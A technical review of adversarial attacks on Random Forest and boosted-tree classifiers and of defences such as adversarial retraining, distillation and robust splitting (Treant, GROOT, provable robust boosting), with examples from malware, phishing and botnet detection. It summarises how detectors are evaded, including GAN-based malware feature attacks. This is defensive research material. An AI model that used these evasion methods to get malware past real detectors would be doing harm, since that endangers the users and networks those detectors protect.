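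The owner can also search for adversarial examples by querying the forest itself, changing an input and keeping the changes that lower the forest's score for the correct class. This finds points on the forest's boundary, including some that no surrogate-based search would find. A search limited to a few hundred queries per input will still miss many evasions.

The owner knows every threshold, so they can also use exact evasion search or its faster approximations. These can find weaknesses that queries and surrogates miss, but exact search is usually too slow to run on every training input in every round. Even a perfect search typically returns only one point per input, the closest under one norm, while the possible evasions fill whole regions.

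### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tried the tree-search approach in 2016 on an XGBoost model that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosting adds one tree at a time, so they could make new adversarial examples before each tree. They changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, choosing the changes that made the current model as wrong as possible. The limit of 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, was too small to turn a 2 into a 6. They trained the next tree on the original and altered images together. Over 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million adversarial images, but on no more than 24,000 images in any one round.

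Producing so many examples required a fast search. For each image, Kantchelian and colleagues found the leaves in every tree that the image could reach if one pixel changed, and recorded which pixel had to change and to what range of values. This let them find the best single-pixel change in one pass through the model, and they repeated the pass to build up the full attack.

They had to increase the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6 to keep the error rate acceptable. The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original. On 1,990 test images, this is about four errors instead of five, and the researchers had tuned their models on those same images. Hardening did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the difference is too small to show an improvement.

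Under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the hardened model became the most robust in the comparison, ahead of the neural network and the support vector machine. The exact solver was still running after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasion it found within an hour, which may change more pixels than necessary.

Under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, the hardened model was much easier to fool than the original. One possible reason is that the attack used in training changed only a few pixels, but by any amount. Such training rewards a model for spreading its decision over many pixels, but not for keeping its thresholds away from the pixels' usual values. An attack that shifts every pixel slightly could then cross many thresholds at once. FGSM and PGD do this when they use an L∞ budget, so the hardened model might have been more exposed to a surrogate attack than the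 original, but nobody tested this.

The trees in a Random Forest train independently, so there is no equivalent point at which to renew the adversarial examples. The owner has to refit the whole forest in each round.

### How a weak test misleads

Testing whether retraining hardened a forest requires an attack, and some attacks barely work on trees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compares three attacks that query the target directly, without a surrogate.

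- ZOO estimates the gradient. It increases one feature slightly, divides the change in the model's loss by the size of the increase, and repeats this for the other features.
- Square Attack changes randomly chosen groups of features and keeps a change if the loss rises. Each input got 150 queries.
- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels. It searches for the decision boundary, samples points around it to estimate a direction, and repeats.

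They attacked Random Forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets. They also retrained models on two of these: a set of phishing web addresses with 48 features, and UNSW-NB15, a network-traffic benchmark with 43. On both, each model had 200 trees, with at most 12 levels per tree in the forests and 6 in the XGBoost models. The largest attack budget, ε_max, allowed each feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

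To summarise performance over all the budgets, they used the *Robustness Index*:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, integrated from 0 to ε_max.

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack with budget ε, so the index is the average accuracy over the range. A model whose answers never changed under attack would score its clean accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
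|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Forest, phishing | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

Square Attack cut the XGBoost phishing model's average accuracy to 36%, but the model looks almost invulnerable when tested with ZOO at the same budgets. ZOO's gradient estimates, like the exact gradient, are near zero on a piecewise-constant model, so ZOO moves the input in an essentially random direction.

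Rajhans and Khawarey raised the number of ZOO's steps from 20 to 200, but the index for this model stayed at 0.920 on the smaller sample used for that test. When they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the average gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on all four datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

ZOO worked somewhat better on forests, which the researchers attribute to the smoothing effect of averaging many trees. A forest's output is still piecewise constant, but these forests had deeper trees and probably more thresholds that a small increase in a feature value could cross.

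### Retraining on Square Attack examples

Rajhans and Khawarey then generated Square Attack examples from each dataset's training data at the full budget of 0.3, equal in number to 25% of the training set, and retrained each model once on the combined data. The table gives the index under Square Attack before and after retraining.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 |
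| Forest, phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.184 | 0.340 |

The XGBoost model for UNSW-NB15 gained less, at 0.075. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points for the three models in the table.

After retraining, the phishing XGBoost model's score under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, but its average accuracy under Square Attack doubled. An owner who relied on ZOO would have concluded that retraining had weakened the model.

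The gain for the UNSW-NB15 forest looks less impressive at individual budgets. Before retraining, its accuracy was near zero at ε = 0.167 and above. After retraining, it was 32% at 0.167 but only 7% at 0.3, the largest budget, even though the training examples came from an attack with that budget. Random guessing between the two classes would get about 50% on balanced data.

The improvement did not extend to other attacks. The forest's index rose by 0.006 under ZOO and not at all under HopSkipJump, although both attacks had been reducing its accuracy, so there was room for a gain. The XGBoost model on the same dataset improved under all three attacks, including by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which the researchers reasonably interpret as evidence of genuine hardening. For the forest, the evidence shows only better resistance to the attack used in training.

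Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the phishing forest's decline to an excessive training budget and suggest choosing a smaller one by cross-validation. But the decline of 0.049 could be partly or wholly noise. They ran Square Attack on only 300 test inputs per model, so an accuracy of about 0.75 has a standard error of 0.025. The unhardened forest scored 0.793 in the main comparison and 0.769 in the retraining experiment, and each retraining result comes from a single run. The XGBoost gain of 0.383 is far too large to be noise.

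The large gain has a different weakness, which is that the altered examples don't correspond to real web pages. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing features as binary or three-valued, though they also mention some with wide ranges, such as address length. As in the malware study, the budget can change a yes-or-no feature only by a fraction, here at most 0.15, and no real page has a fractional value for such a feature.

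Such a fractional move matters only if a threshold lies very close to one of the allowed values. XGBoost's histogram-based training can put a threshold exactly at a value found in the data, whereas scikit-learn's forests normally use midpoints between values. This could explain why XGBoost did so much worse than the forest on phishing, and why retraining helped so much with almost no downside: the attacked copies supply intermediate values that push the thresholds into the gap between the allowed values. The paper doesn't report where the thresholds were, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a large part of the gain came from blocking inputs that no phisher could send.

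### The Flash malware forest

Retraining had already failed against a surrogate attack in 2017, when it made a Flash malware detector only slightly more robust. Maiorca and colleagues took 1,000 malicious files from the detector's training set and made three adversarial versions of each by adding 50, 100 and 150 features. They added these 3,000 examples to the original training set of roughly 3,300 files, retrained the forest, and attacked it again using a support vector machine as the surrogate.

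The researchers explain this by distinguishing two ways of evading a detector. In *blind-spot evasion*, the altered file lands in a part of feature space with little or no training data, where the classifier's answer is more or less arbitrary. Adding labelled examples there should fix this. In *mimicry evasion*, the altered file has the same feature values as benign files, so no classifier can separate them without new features.

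They also split the damage from an attack into two parts. Let f* be the best possible classifier for ordinary data and f′ the best for attacked data. E is the error rate on ordinary data and E_a the rate on attacked data. Then

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)].

The first bracket is the extra error that remains after ideal retraining, and it measures how weak the features are. The second is the error that retraining can remove.

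Neither bracket is easy to measure directly, so Maiorca and colleagues estimated how far the attacked malware overlapped with benign files. Their measure is 0 if an attack adds no overlap and 0.5 if it makes two perfectly separate classes identical. For attacks on the original support vector machine, it was 0.045 after 50 changes and 0.076 after 100. For attacks on the retrained machine, it was 0.081 after 50 changes and 0.131 after 100. Retraining had closed some of the blind spots, and later attacks resembled benign files more closely.

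These figures come from a crude model that treats both classes as normal distributions with equal spread. Even if the model is right, 0.131 is far from complete overlap. Retraining also barely affected the detection of ordinary files, which Maiorca and colleagues attribute to attacked files remaining quite different from benign ones. Weak features are therefore probably only part of the explanation. The forest may also have learned too little from the examples it was given.

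Retraining had one clear benefit, which was better detection of newer malware. When both forests were trained on malware first seen before 2016 and tested on malware from 2016, the ordinary forest detected 65.7% and the retrained one 75%. New malware is often a modified version of old malware, and the adversarial examples apparently helped the forest recognize such modifications.

### Retraining compared with softer labels

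Some of the failures above might come from labels that mark every file as either malicious or benign, which gives the trees no information about borderline cases. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) replaces these labels with fractions, adapting *defensive distillation*, a method for neural networks.

Their method uses two forests. The first, with 894 trees, trains on the ordinary labels. The share of its trees that vote "malicious" on a training example becomes that example's new label. In the three-tree forest, an input with two malicious votes would get the label 0.67. The second forest has 1,352 trees and learns to predict these fractions. It makes the final decision by rounding its output to 0 or 1. Neither forest is trained on adversarial examples.

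Apruzzese and colleagues tested the method on recorded traffic from six families of botnets, networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. To disguise the traffic, they increased a connection's duration, bytes and packets in fixed steps, by up to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets, and recalculated dependent features such as bytes per second. For comparison, they retrained an ordinary forest with 10% of the altered traffic in its training data.

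| Forest | Ordinary botnet traffic detected | Altered botnet traffic detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Retrained | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Fractional labels | 97.5% | 51.5% |

Retraining nearly doubled detection of the altered traffic, and fractional labels raised it almost as much without needing examples of the attack, but both forests still missed about half of the altered traffic. The retrained forest may also have had an unfair advantage, because its extra training examples came from the same collections used to test it.

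The attacker used no surrogate and never adapted. They applied the same fixed increases to every forest, so these may not be the changes that a hardened forest handles worst. This matters particularly for distillation. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers broke the neural-network version with an attack designed against it, but dismiss that threat as unrealistic because the attacker had full access to the model. They didn't try fitting a surrogate to the second forest's outputs, which would require much less access.

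### A second attack through a new surrogate

The experiment by Hoang and colleagues includes this missing step. It builds on MalGAN, an attack that Hu and Tan (2017) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* for use against detectors that check which system functions a program calls. Each program is represented as a list of 160 yes-or-no features, one per function. As in the Flash study, the attack can add features but not remove them.

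MalGAN trains two neural networks together, a *generator* and a surrogate. The generator takes a malicious program's features and some random numbers, and outputs calls to add to the program. In each round, the target labels the generator's output and some benign programs, and the surrogate learns to reproduce those labels. The generator then uses the surrogate's gradients to make its next output look more benign. The surrogate therefore keeps learning about the part of the target's boundary that the attack is approaching, whereas a surrogate trained once on ordinary data may be inaccurate there.

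In Hu and Tan's experiment, the attack reduced a forest's detection rate on test malware from 95.4% to 0.2%. When the attacker and the forest's owner had separate training data, detection still fell to 0.8%. Hu and Tan argued that retraining would give little protection, because the attacker could retrain the generator too.

Hoang and colleagues tested this on 20,000 programs with three versions of the attack. Their own version, Mal-D2GAN, adds a network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real benign programs, so the generator must fool that network too. For each version, they attacked a forest, retrained it on the resulting examples, then retrained the attacker's networks against the new forest. The table gives the share of adversarial malware that the forest detected.

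| Attack | Original forest | Retrained forest, old examples | Retrained forest, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mal-D2GAN | 2.4% | 100% | 0.29% |
| MalGAN | 31.8% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Mal-LSGAN | 20.6% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column shows what an owner would measure by testing the retrained forest on saved attacks. It is 100% in every row and does not indicate how well the forest will detect the next attack. With Mal-D2GAN and MalGAN, the retrained forest detected a smaller share of the new malware than the original forest had detected of the old.

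Mal-LSGAN's second attack failed completely against the forest but succeeded against a single decision tree, which detected only 20% of the new examples. The failure could mean that retraining sometimes works, but GANs are known to be unstable to train, and the attacker's may have failed to learn. One run per attack isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, an owner could hardly rely on the failure, since the attacker can switch to another version.

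Hoang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the retrained forest, so the number of harmless programs it flags is unknown. A detector that labelled every program malicious would also score 100% on the old examples. Their attacker could add any number of calls, which makes evasion much easier than under a tight limit such as ε = 0.1. The adversarial examples are also lists of features, and the paper reports no working programs built from them.

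There is less evidence for attacks limited by a perturbation budget, ε. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained a forest on FGSM or PGD examples, fitted a new surrogate to it, and attacked it again within the same ε. The Flash study, from 2017, comes closest if its surrogate was trained on the enlarged training set, as the paper's general description implies. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reported the steepest fall in a forest's accuracy under a transfer attack but tested no defence.

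## Can trees be grown to withstand the worst case?

Retraining gives the usual training algorithm more examples but doesn't change how it chooses splits. *Robust splitting* instead scores each possible split by how well it separates the classes after an attacker has moved the training points. In a 2025 comparison on fraud data, the worst attack within a tiny budget cut an ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%, while a forest with robust splits still scored 76%. The protection extends to surrogate attacks, but only for changes within the norm and budget that the owner chose in advance.

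### Scoring a split by its worst outcome

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced robust splitting in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, a training point can cross a candidate split on feature j at threshold η only if its value of feature j is within ε of η. The attacker can put each of these ambiguous points on either side of the split.

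Let S(j, η, I′) be the ordinary score of the split on a set of points I′, with higher scores for better separation. The robust score is the lowest score the attacker can cause:

RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, I′),

where the minimum covers every set I′ that results from moving each training point by at most ε. The algorithm picks the feature and threshold with the highest RS, which makes training a max-min problem. (Papers that minimise a loss instead of maximising a score call it min-max.)

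Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten points that have two features. A horizontal split, on the second feature, classifies eight of the ten correctly. But all ten lie within ε of the threshold, so an attacker can push every correctly classified point across it and reduce accuracy to zero. A vertical split, on the first feature, classifies only seven correctly, but the attacker can't push any of those seven across, so accuracy stays at 70% under attack. Ordinary training chooses the horizontal split, while robust splitting chooses the vertical one.

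The scores behind this choice are easy to work out with five points of each class. A common score is the Gini impurity, which is 1 − p² − q² for a group with class shares p and q. It is 0 for a single-class group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The impurity of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by their sizes. A lower impurity means a better split, so the attacker tries to raise it.

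Suppose there are five points of each class. The horizontal split puts four points of class A and one of class B on one side, and one of A and four of B on the other, for an impurity of 0.32. The vertical split puts four of A and two of B on one side, and one of A and three of B on the other, for an impurity of 0.42. The horizontal split is better when no attacker moves the points. But if an attacker can move all ten to the same side of the horizontal threshold, that split's impurity rises to 0.50. If no point can cross the vertical threshold, the vertical split stays at 0.42 and becomes the better choice.

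### The four-case shortcut

Finding the worst placement exactly is slow. With ten ambiguous points there are 1,024 placements, and with forty there are more than a trillion, for every candidate threshold on every feature. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases:

- no point moves;
- all ambiguous points go to the left;
- all ambiguous points go to the right;
- every ambiguous point switches sides.

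The lowest of the four scores approximates RS. For single trees that use information gain, an older splitting score, the method uses a slower approximation. It moves points until the left side holds about the same fraction of each class, because the split then gives almost no information about the class.

Both approximations share a weakness with the impurity score itself, because impurity doesn't depend on the label a leaf will output. In the ten-point example, the attack that reduces accuracy to zero moves the eight correctly classified points across the split and leaves the remaining two in place. Each side then holds five points, all of the wrong class, so the impurity is 0, the best possible score. Another placement exposes the bad split in this example, but in general the impurity after an attack is only a proxy for the errors the attack causes.

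Chen and colleagues scaled all features from 0 to 1 and tested the method with exact evasion search. The table gives the average smallest L∞ change needed for evasion, so larger is better.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, breast cancer | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.244 | 0.396 |
| Forest, diabetes | 76.0% | 75.3% | 0.072 | 0.154 |
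| Forest, digits 2 and 6 | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.121 | 0.341 |
| XGBoost, digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| XGBoost, cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |

Kantchelian and colleagues had tried adversarial boosting on the digit task, and it made their model easier to fool under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Robust splitting made the model harder to fool under all three, raising the average L2 change needed to fool it from 0.182 to 0.781. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting failed because the earliest trees, which were trained on few adversarial examples, stayed in the final model. Robust splitting accounts for the attacker when growing every tree, including the first.

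In the last row, the model lost 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences with eight features, while the smallest change grew by only 0.02.

The three-tree forest shows another limit of robust splitting, which protects the training points but protects new inputs only to the extent that they resemble those points. In the forest's training data, benign examples have values of at most 0.40 on every feature, and malicious ones have values of at least 0.60. With ε = 0.09, no training point can reach the thresholds at 0.50, so no other threshold has a better robust score and the forest stays the same. But the malicious input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) is closer to the thresholds on x1 and x2 than any training example is, and lowering both features by 0.08 still evades the forest.

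### An exact robust loss

Chen and colleagues did not guarantee that their approximation would find the worst attack. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed how to compute the exact effect of the worst L∞ attack on an ensemble of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The computation is fast enough to use in training.

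Let the label y be +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, and let F(x) be the sum of the stumps' outputs. The ensemble is right when the margin yF(x) is positive. Under an L∞ budget the attacker can change each feature independently, and each stump looks at only one feature. The worst case therefore splits into a separate small problem for each feature k:

min yF(x + δ) = Σₖ min y Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ), with every |δₖ| ≤ ε,

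where Fₖ is the sum of the stumps that use feature k. Several stumps may share a feature, but Fₖ only changes at their thresholds, so the algorithm sorts the thresholds and checks the value in each interval within reach.

The three-tree forest is an ensemble of stumps if each tree outputs +1 for "malicious" and −1 for "benign". The input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) has a margin of 3. With ε = 0.07, the attacker can flip the first tree but not the other two, so the worst margin is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Because this is positive, no change within the budget can evade the forest. With ε = 0.08, the attacker can flip the second tree too, and the worst margin is −1. Exact evasion search gave the same answers, but this method needs no solver.

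To train the ensemble, Andriushchenko and Hein minimise the *robust loss*, the ordinary loss evaluated at the worst margin. The ordinary loss is e raised to minus the margin, so the input above has a loss of 0.05 without an attack and a robust loss of 0.37 at ε = 0.07. For each candidate threshold, the robust loss is a convex function of the new stump's two output values, so any local minimum is also the global minimum and a simple search finds the best values.

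### A certificate for trees

Deeper trees break this calculation, because one tree may depend on several features and one feature may affect many trees. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst output of each tree separately and add the results:

min yF(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min y fₜ(x + δ),

where fₜ is the t-th tree. For one tree, the minimum only requires checking which leaves the altered input could reach. If the sum on the right is positive, it is a certificate for that input. If it isn't, the input may still be robust.

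A small example shows how the sum can be too pessimistic. Tree A votes malicious when x1 exceeds 0.50, tree B votes malicious when x1 is below 0.60, and tree C always votes malicious. A malicious input has x1 = 0.55, and ε is 0.1. The attacker can flip A by lowering x1 or B by raising it, and the sum counts both flips, giving −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. But x1 can't move both ways at once, so the real worst margin is 1 and the input is robust.

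Training minimises the loss at this pessimistic margin. For each training point, the algorithm keeps the sum of the earlier trees' worst outputs. It chooses a new tree's splits and leaf values to minimise the loss when that tree's own worst output is added to the sum. It then prunes the tree, if necessary, so that every addition lowers the bound on the training loss.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared boosted trees of depth 4 on eight two-class tasks and measured robust accuracy with exact search. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

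| Dataset and ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four-case splitting | Robust loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% / 19.0% | 100% / 73.0% | 99.3% / 86.9% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% / 44.8% | 73.4% / 53.2% | 77.9% / 59.7% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
| Cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6% / 62.4% | 89.1% / 75.2% | 89.8% / 75.8% | 93.1% / 78.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6% / 10.4% | 97.7% / 84.9% | 99.5% / 93.1% | 99.3% / 96.2% |

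Their method had the highest robust accuracy on all eight tasks. The conditions favoured adversarial training, because the attacks used in training and testing had the same norm and budget. But training on examples from a simple random search still protected the trees less than training against the worst case.

The certificate was also nearly exact for models trained against it. The share of test inputs it failed to certify was at most half a percentage point higher than the share that exact search could not prove robust. For ordinary models, the gap was up to ten points, so a missing certificate is not proof that an ordinary ensemble is weak.

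On the digits, the robust model placed almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while the ordinary and adversarially trained models often split very close to 0 or 1. Demontis and colleagues had traced successful transfer to thresholds this extreme, and training against the worst case removes them.

### Why a certificate covers surrogate attacks

None of these experiments used a surrogate, but their results still apply to surrogate attacks. A certificate covers every point within the budget, whether an attacker finds it with FGSM on a neural network, by repeated queries or by reading the trees. If a model has a robust accuracy of 96.2% at ε = 0.3 under exact search, no transfer attack on the same test inputs can push its accuracy below 96.2% with that budget. This holds even if the attacker fits a new surrogate to the hardened model, the step that defeated the retrained forest of Hoang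 and colleagues.

Training for the worst case may provide more protection than necessary if an owner fears only transfer attacks, which usually do less damage than exact search. Vos and Verwer (2020) made robust splitting much faster in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, but left transfer attacks on their trees to future work. The accuracy a robustly grown forest would keep under an actual surrogate attack, beyond the guaranteed minimum, has to be measured separately.

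### Attackers with rules and costs

An L∞ budget treats all features alike, which is rarely realistic for tabular data. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) lets the model's owner describe the attacker with rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the range of values to which it applies, how far the attacker can move the feature, and how much of the attacker's total budget the move uses. The attacker can apply any sequence of rules until that budget runs out.

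In a dataset used to predict income from census answers, for example, an attacker could understate their education by one level for 20 units of budget, add up to $2,000 of capital gains for 50, or add up to four weekly working hours for 100. The total budget ranged from 30 to 120 units.

Their algorithm, Treant, also corrects two faults in the four-case method. The first is that the four-case method fixes the placement of the points before it works out what the leaves should predict. Treant solves for both together. For an ambiguous point with label y, it charges the larger of the two possible losses,

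max{ ℓ(left prediction, y), ℓ(right prediction, y) },

and it picks the two predictions that minimise the total. This covers every placement without listing them, because each point's worst side depends only on the two predictions.

The second fault comes from growing trees one split at a time. A later split can give the attacker a better option than the one the earlier split guarded against. Calzavara and colleagues show this with a regression tree whose loss is the sum of squared errors, trained on seven points labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split sends the first three points left and the others right, and the attacker can move only the point labelled 0 to the other side.

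| Tree | Predictions | Loss under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 left, 2 right | 5.00 |
| Robust split | −1.5 left, 1.6 right | 3.70 |
| Robust split, right side split again | −1.5 left, 1 and 2 right | 3.75 |
| The same, with Treant's constraint | −1.5 left, 1.5 and 2 right | 3.00 |

In the third row, the new split fits the points on the right better, but it lowers the attacked point's loss there to 1. The attacker now does more damage by leaving that point on the left, where its loss is 2.25, so the total loss rises. Treant prevents this by requiring the attacker's old choice to remain at least as damaging as the alternatives, which here raises the prediction from 1 to 1.5. Calzavara and colleagues call this property *attack invariance*.

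They built Random Forests from such trees and compared them with adversarial boosting and the four-case method under an exhaustive attack. The table gives the ROC AUC at the largest budget. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Four-case splitting | Treant forest |
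|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

The results are less impressive when measured by accuracy. On the credit data, the Treant forest was 80.9% accurate under attack. A model that predicts "no default" for everyone would score about 78%, and no attack could change its predictions. The other two methods scored slightly lower than this model would.

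The test also partly explains the four-case method's poor results. Chen and colleagues designed the method for L∞ attacks, and when Vos and Verwer compared the methods under an L∞ attack on fourteen datasets, it averaged only about two points below Treant.

### A formula for the worst placement

Treant's main drawback is its long running time, which *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) attributes to the iterative solver Treant needs for every split. Vos and Verwer's algorithm, GROOT, goes back to Gini impurity and finds the worst placement with a formula.

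The formula is simplest when only malicious points can move. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of benign points on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the numbers of malicious points that must stay on each side, and I₁ the number of ambiguous malicious points. Impurity is highest when both sides have the same mix of classes. This happens when the attacker puts x of the ambiguous points on the left, where

x = (L₀R₁ + L₀I₁ − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀).

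The algorithm limits x to the range from 0 to I₁ and compares the whole numbers on either side of x. This is enough because impurity rises steadily up to the maximum and falls steadily after it.

For example, suppose there are 6 benign points on the left and 4 on the right, 1 fixed malicious point on the left and 3 on the right, and 6 ambiguous malicious points that start on the right. Before any points move, the split looks useful, with an impurity of 0.36. The formula gives x = (18 + 36 − 4)/10 = 5. Moving five ambiguous points to the left leaves 6 points of each class there and 4 of each on the right, so the impurity rises to 0.50 and the split is worthless. The four-case method sends all six to the left and gets 0.495, which is nearly right and fits the small average gap between the methods.

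GROOT also lets the owner limit how each feature can change. A feature can be fixed, allowed to rise or fall by different amounts, or allowed to take any value. The owner can specify that only malicious examples change, because a harmless user has no reason to make a file look malicious. The owner can also set the share of attackers who are likely to try evasion, which trades robustness for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

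Suppose the three-tree forest is trained with the option to move only malicious examples, which can lower each feature by up to 0.15. The malicious values, which start at 0.60 or more, can then fall as low as 0.45, while the benign values go no higher than 0.40. Any threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 separates the classes, so let all three trees use 0.425. The input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) must now change by 0.155 to evade the forest, up from 0.08. But a benign file at (0.43, 0.45, 0.20) now causes a false alarm, as it did after retraining.

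Vos and Verwer first tested single trees of depth 4, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. On a spam dataset, an ordinary tree kept 34.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 83.7% for Treant, 84.3% for the four-case method and 87.4% for GROOT. GROOT trained about a hundred times faster than Treant on average. On sonar data, robust accuracy was only 43.2% with GROOT and 50.0% with Treant. About 53% of the examples in that dataset belong to the larger class, so always predicting that class would have been more robust than using either tree. Choosing one split at a time doesn't guarantee a good tree, even when each choice takes the attacker into account.

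In the later conference version, Vos and Verwer (2021) extended the tests to Random Forests and image data, and reported training times of seconds to minutes, compared with hours for earlier methods.

### Counting errors and pricing features

Two other methods change what a robust split optimises. FPRDT, short for Fast Provably Robust Decision Tree, replaces impurity with the number of training points that the attacker can get misclassified, which is what the owner cares about. In the ten-point example, this number is ten for the horizontal split and three for the vertical one. Ordinary training avoids counting errors directly because a split can make both sides purer without changing the majority class on either. The number of errors then stays the same, even though the split would help later splits.

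*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, which also reported the hour-long exact searches, keeps robust splitting but changes the model of the attacker. In security data, some features are easy to alter and others hard, and raising a feature may be much easier than lowering it. The method turns an expert's estimates of this difficulty into separate limits on how far each feature can move in each direction. It then uses those limits instead of a single ε to mark ambiguous points. A feature that is hard to alter has few ambiguous points, so the trees rely on it more.

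### The 2025 comparison

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods under the same conditions in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They used at most 10,000 examples from each of six datasets, repeated each experiment seven times, and tuned every model for both clean and robust accuracy. They measured robust accuracy using exact search.

For each dataset, they also looked for the budget ε at which an ordinary, well-tuned forest would lose about a tenth of its correct answers, instead of choosing ε arbitrarily as is usual. The values ranged from 0.06 on the German credit data to 0.00015 on the fraud data.

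The table gives median clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training time in seconds. "Robust boosting" is Andriushchenko and Hein's method. A dash means training or testing did not finish within 48 hours.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Treant forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 92% / 83% / 0.15 | 94% / 92% / 0.53 | 94% / 88% / 0.28 | 91% / 88% / 2,905 | 92% / 90% / 36 |
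| German credit | 73% / 70% / 0.04 | 70% / 69% / 0.57 | 74% / 71% / 0.15 | 69% / 66% / 1,443 | 73% / 72% / 15 |
| Adult income | 85% / 84% / 0.27 | 85% / 84% / 0.63 | 85% / 85% / 0.89 | – | 85% / 85% / 287 |
| Microsoft malware | 58% / 41% / 0.62 | 59% / 58% / 3.2 | 60% / 57% / 4.1 | – | 60% / 60% / 442 |
| Card fraud | 77% / 10% / 0.32 | 77% / 76% / 2.5 | 76% / 73% / 2.2 | – | 78% / 78% / 2,823 |

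GROOT and the four-case method achieve most of the available robustness with a few seconds of training. Robust boosting is slightly more robust on the two hardest datasets but takes more than a hundred times as long to train. Treant is no more robust than GROOT on the two datasets shown where it finished, and it takes thousands of times as long. However, an L∞ attack does not use Treant's flexible rules.

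A model that approves every applicant in the German credit data is right 70% of the time, and the GROOT forest did no better. On that dataset and the income data, the ordinary forest was almost as robust as any other model. Gerlach and colleagues think that tuning it for robust accuracy was enough on both datasets.

The fraud result has the opposite problem. At the chosen budget, an ordinary forest should have lost a tenth of its correct answers, but the one in the table lost almost nine tenths. The study doesn't explain the difference between this forest and the one used to set the budget. The result shows how fragile an ordinary forest can be, but the size of the benefit might differ with another forest.

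The four-case method also worked well in forests but badly in boosted trees, which were only 41% accurate under attack on the fraud data and 46% on the malware data. Gerlach and colleagues could not explain this result, which conflicts with the large improvements Chen and colleagues had found for XGBoost.

Verifying GROOT and four-case forests with exact search took 10 to 100 times longer than training them, and the verification time grew steeply with the number and depth of the trees. An owner who tunes a forest for robust accuracy must repeat the verification for every setting, which is one reason some researchers build ensembles designed for fast verification.

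### When the attacker breaks the assumptions

A certificate for one norm doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different one. This matters most for yes-or-no features. A small L∞ budget can't flip them, so robust splitting treats them as unchangeable and tends to choose them. But a malware author may be able to flip one by adding an unused function call. The surrogate attack of Hoang and colleagues made changes of this kind, and a certificate at ε = 0.3 doesn't rule out any of them. L∞ training could therefore make a malware detector easier to evade, by steering its trees towards features that attackers can easily flip.

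GROOT's per-feature limits offer a remedy. If the owner specifies that attackers can add any call to a malicious program but remove none, a split remains safe only when the presence of a call counts towards "malicious". Many informative splits don't meet this condition, so the detector would probably lose accuracy on ordinary files.

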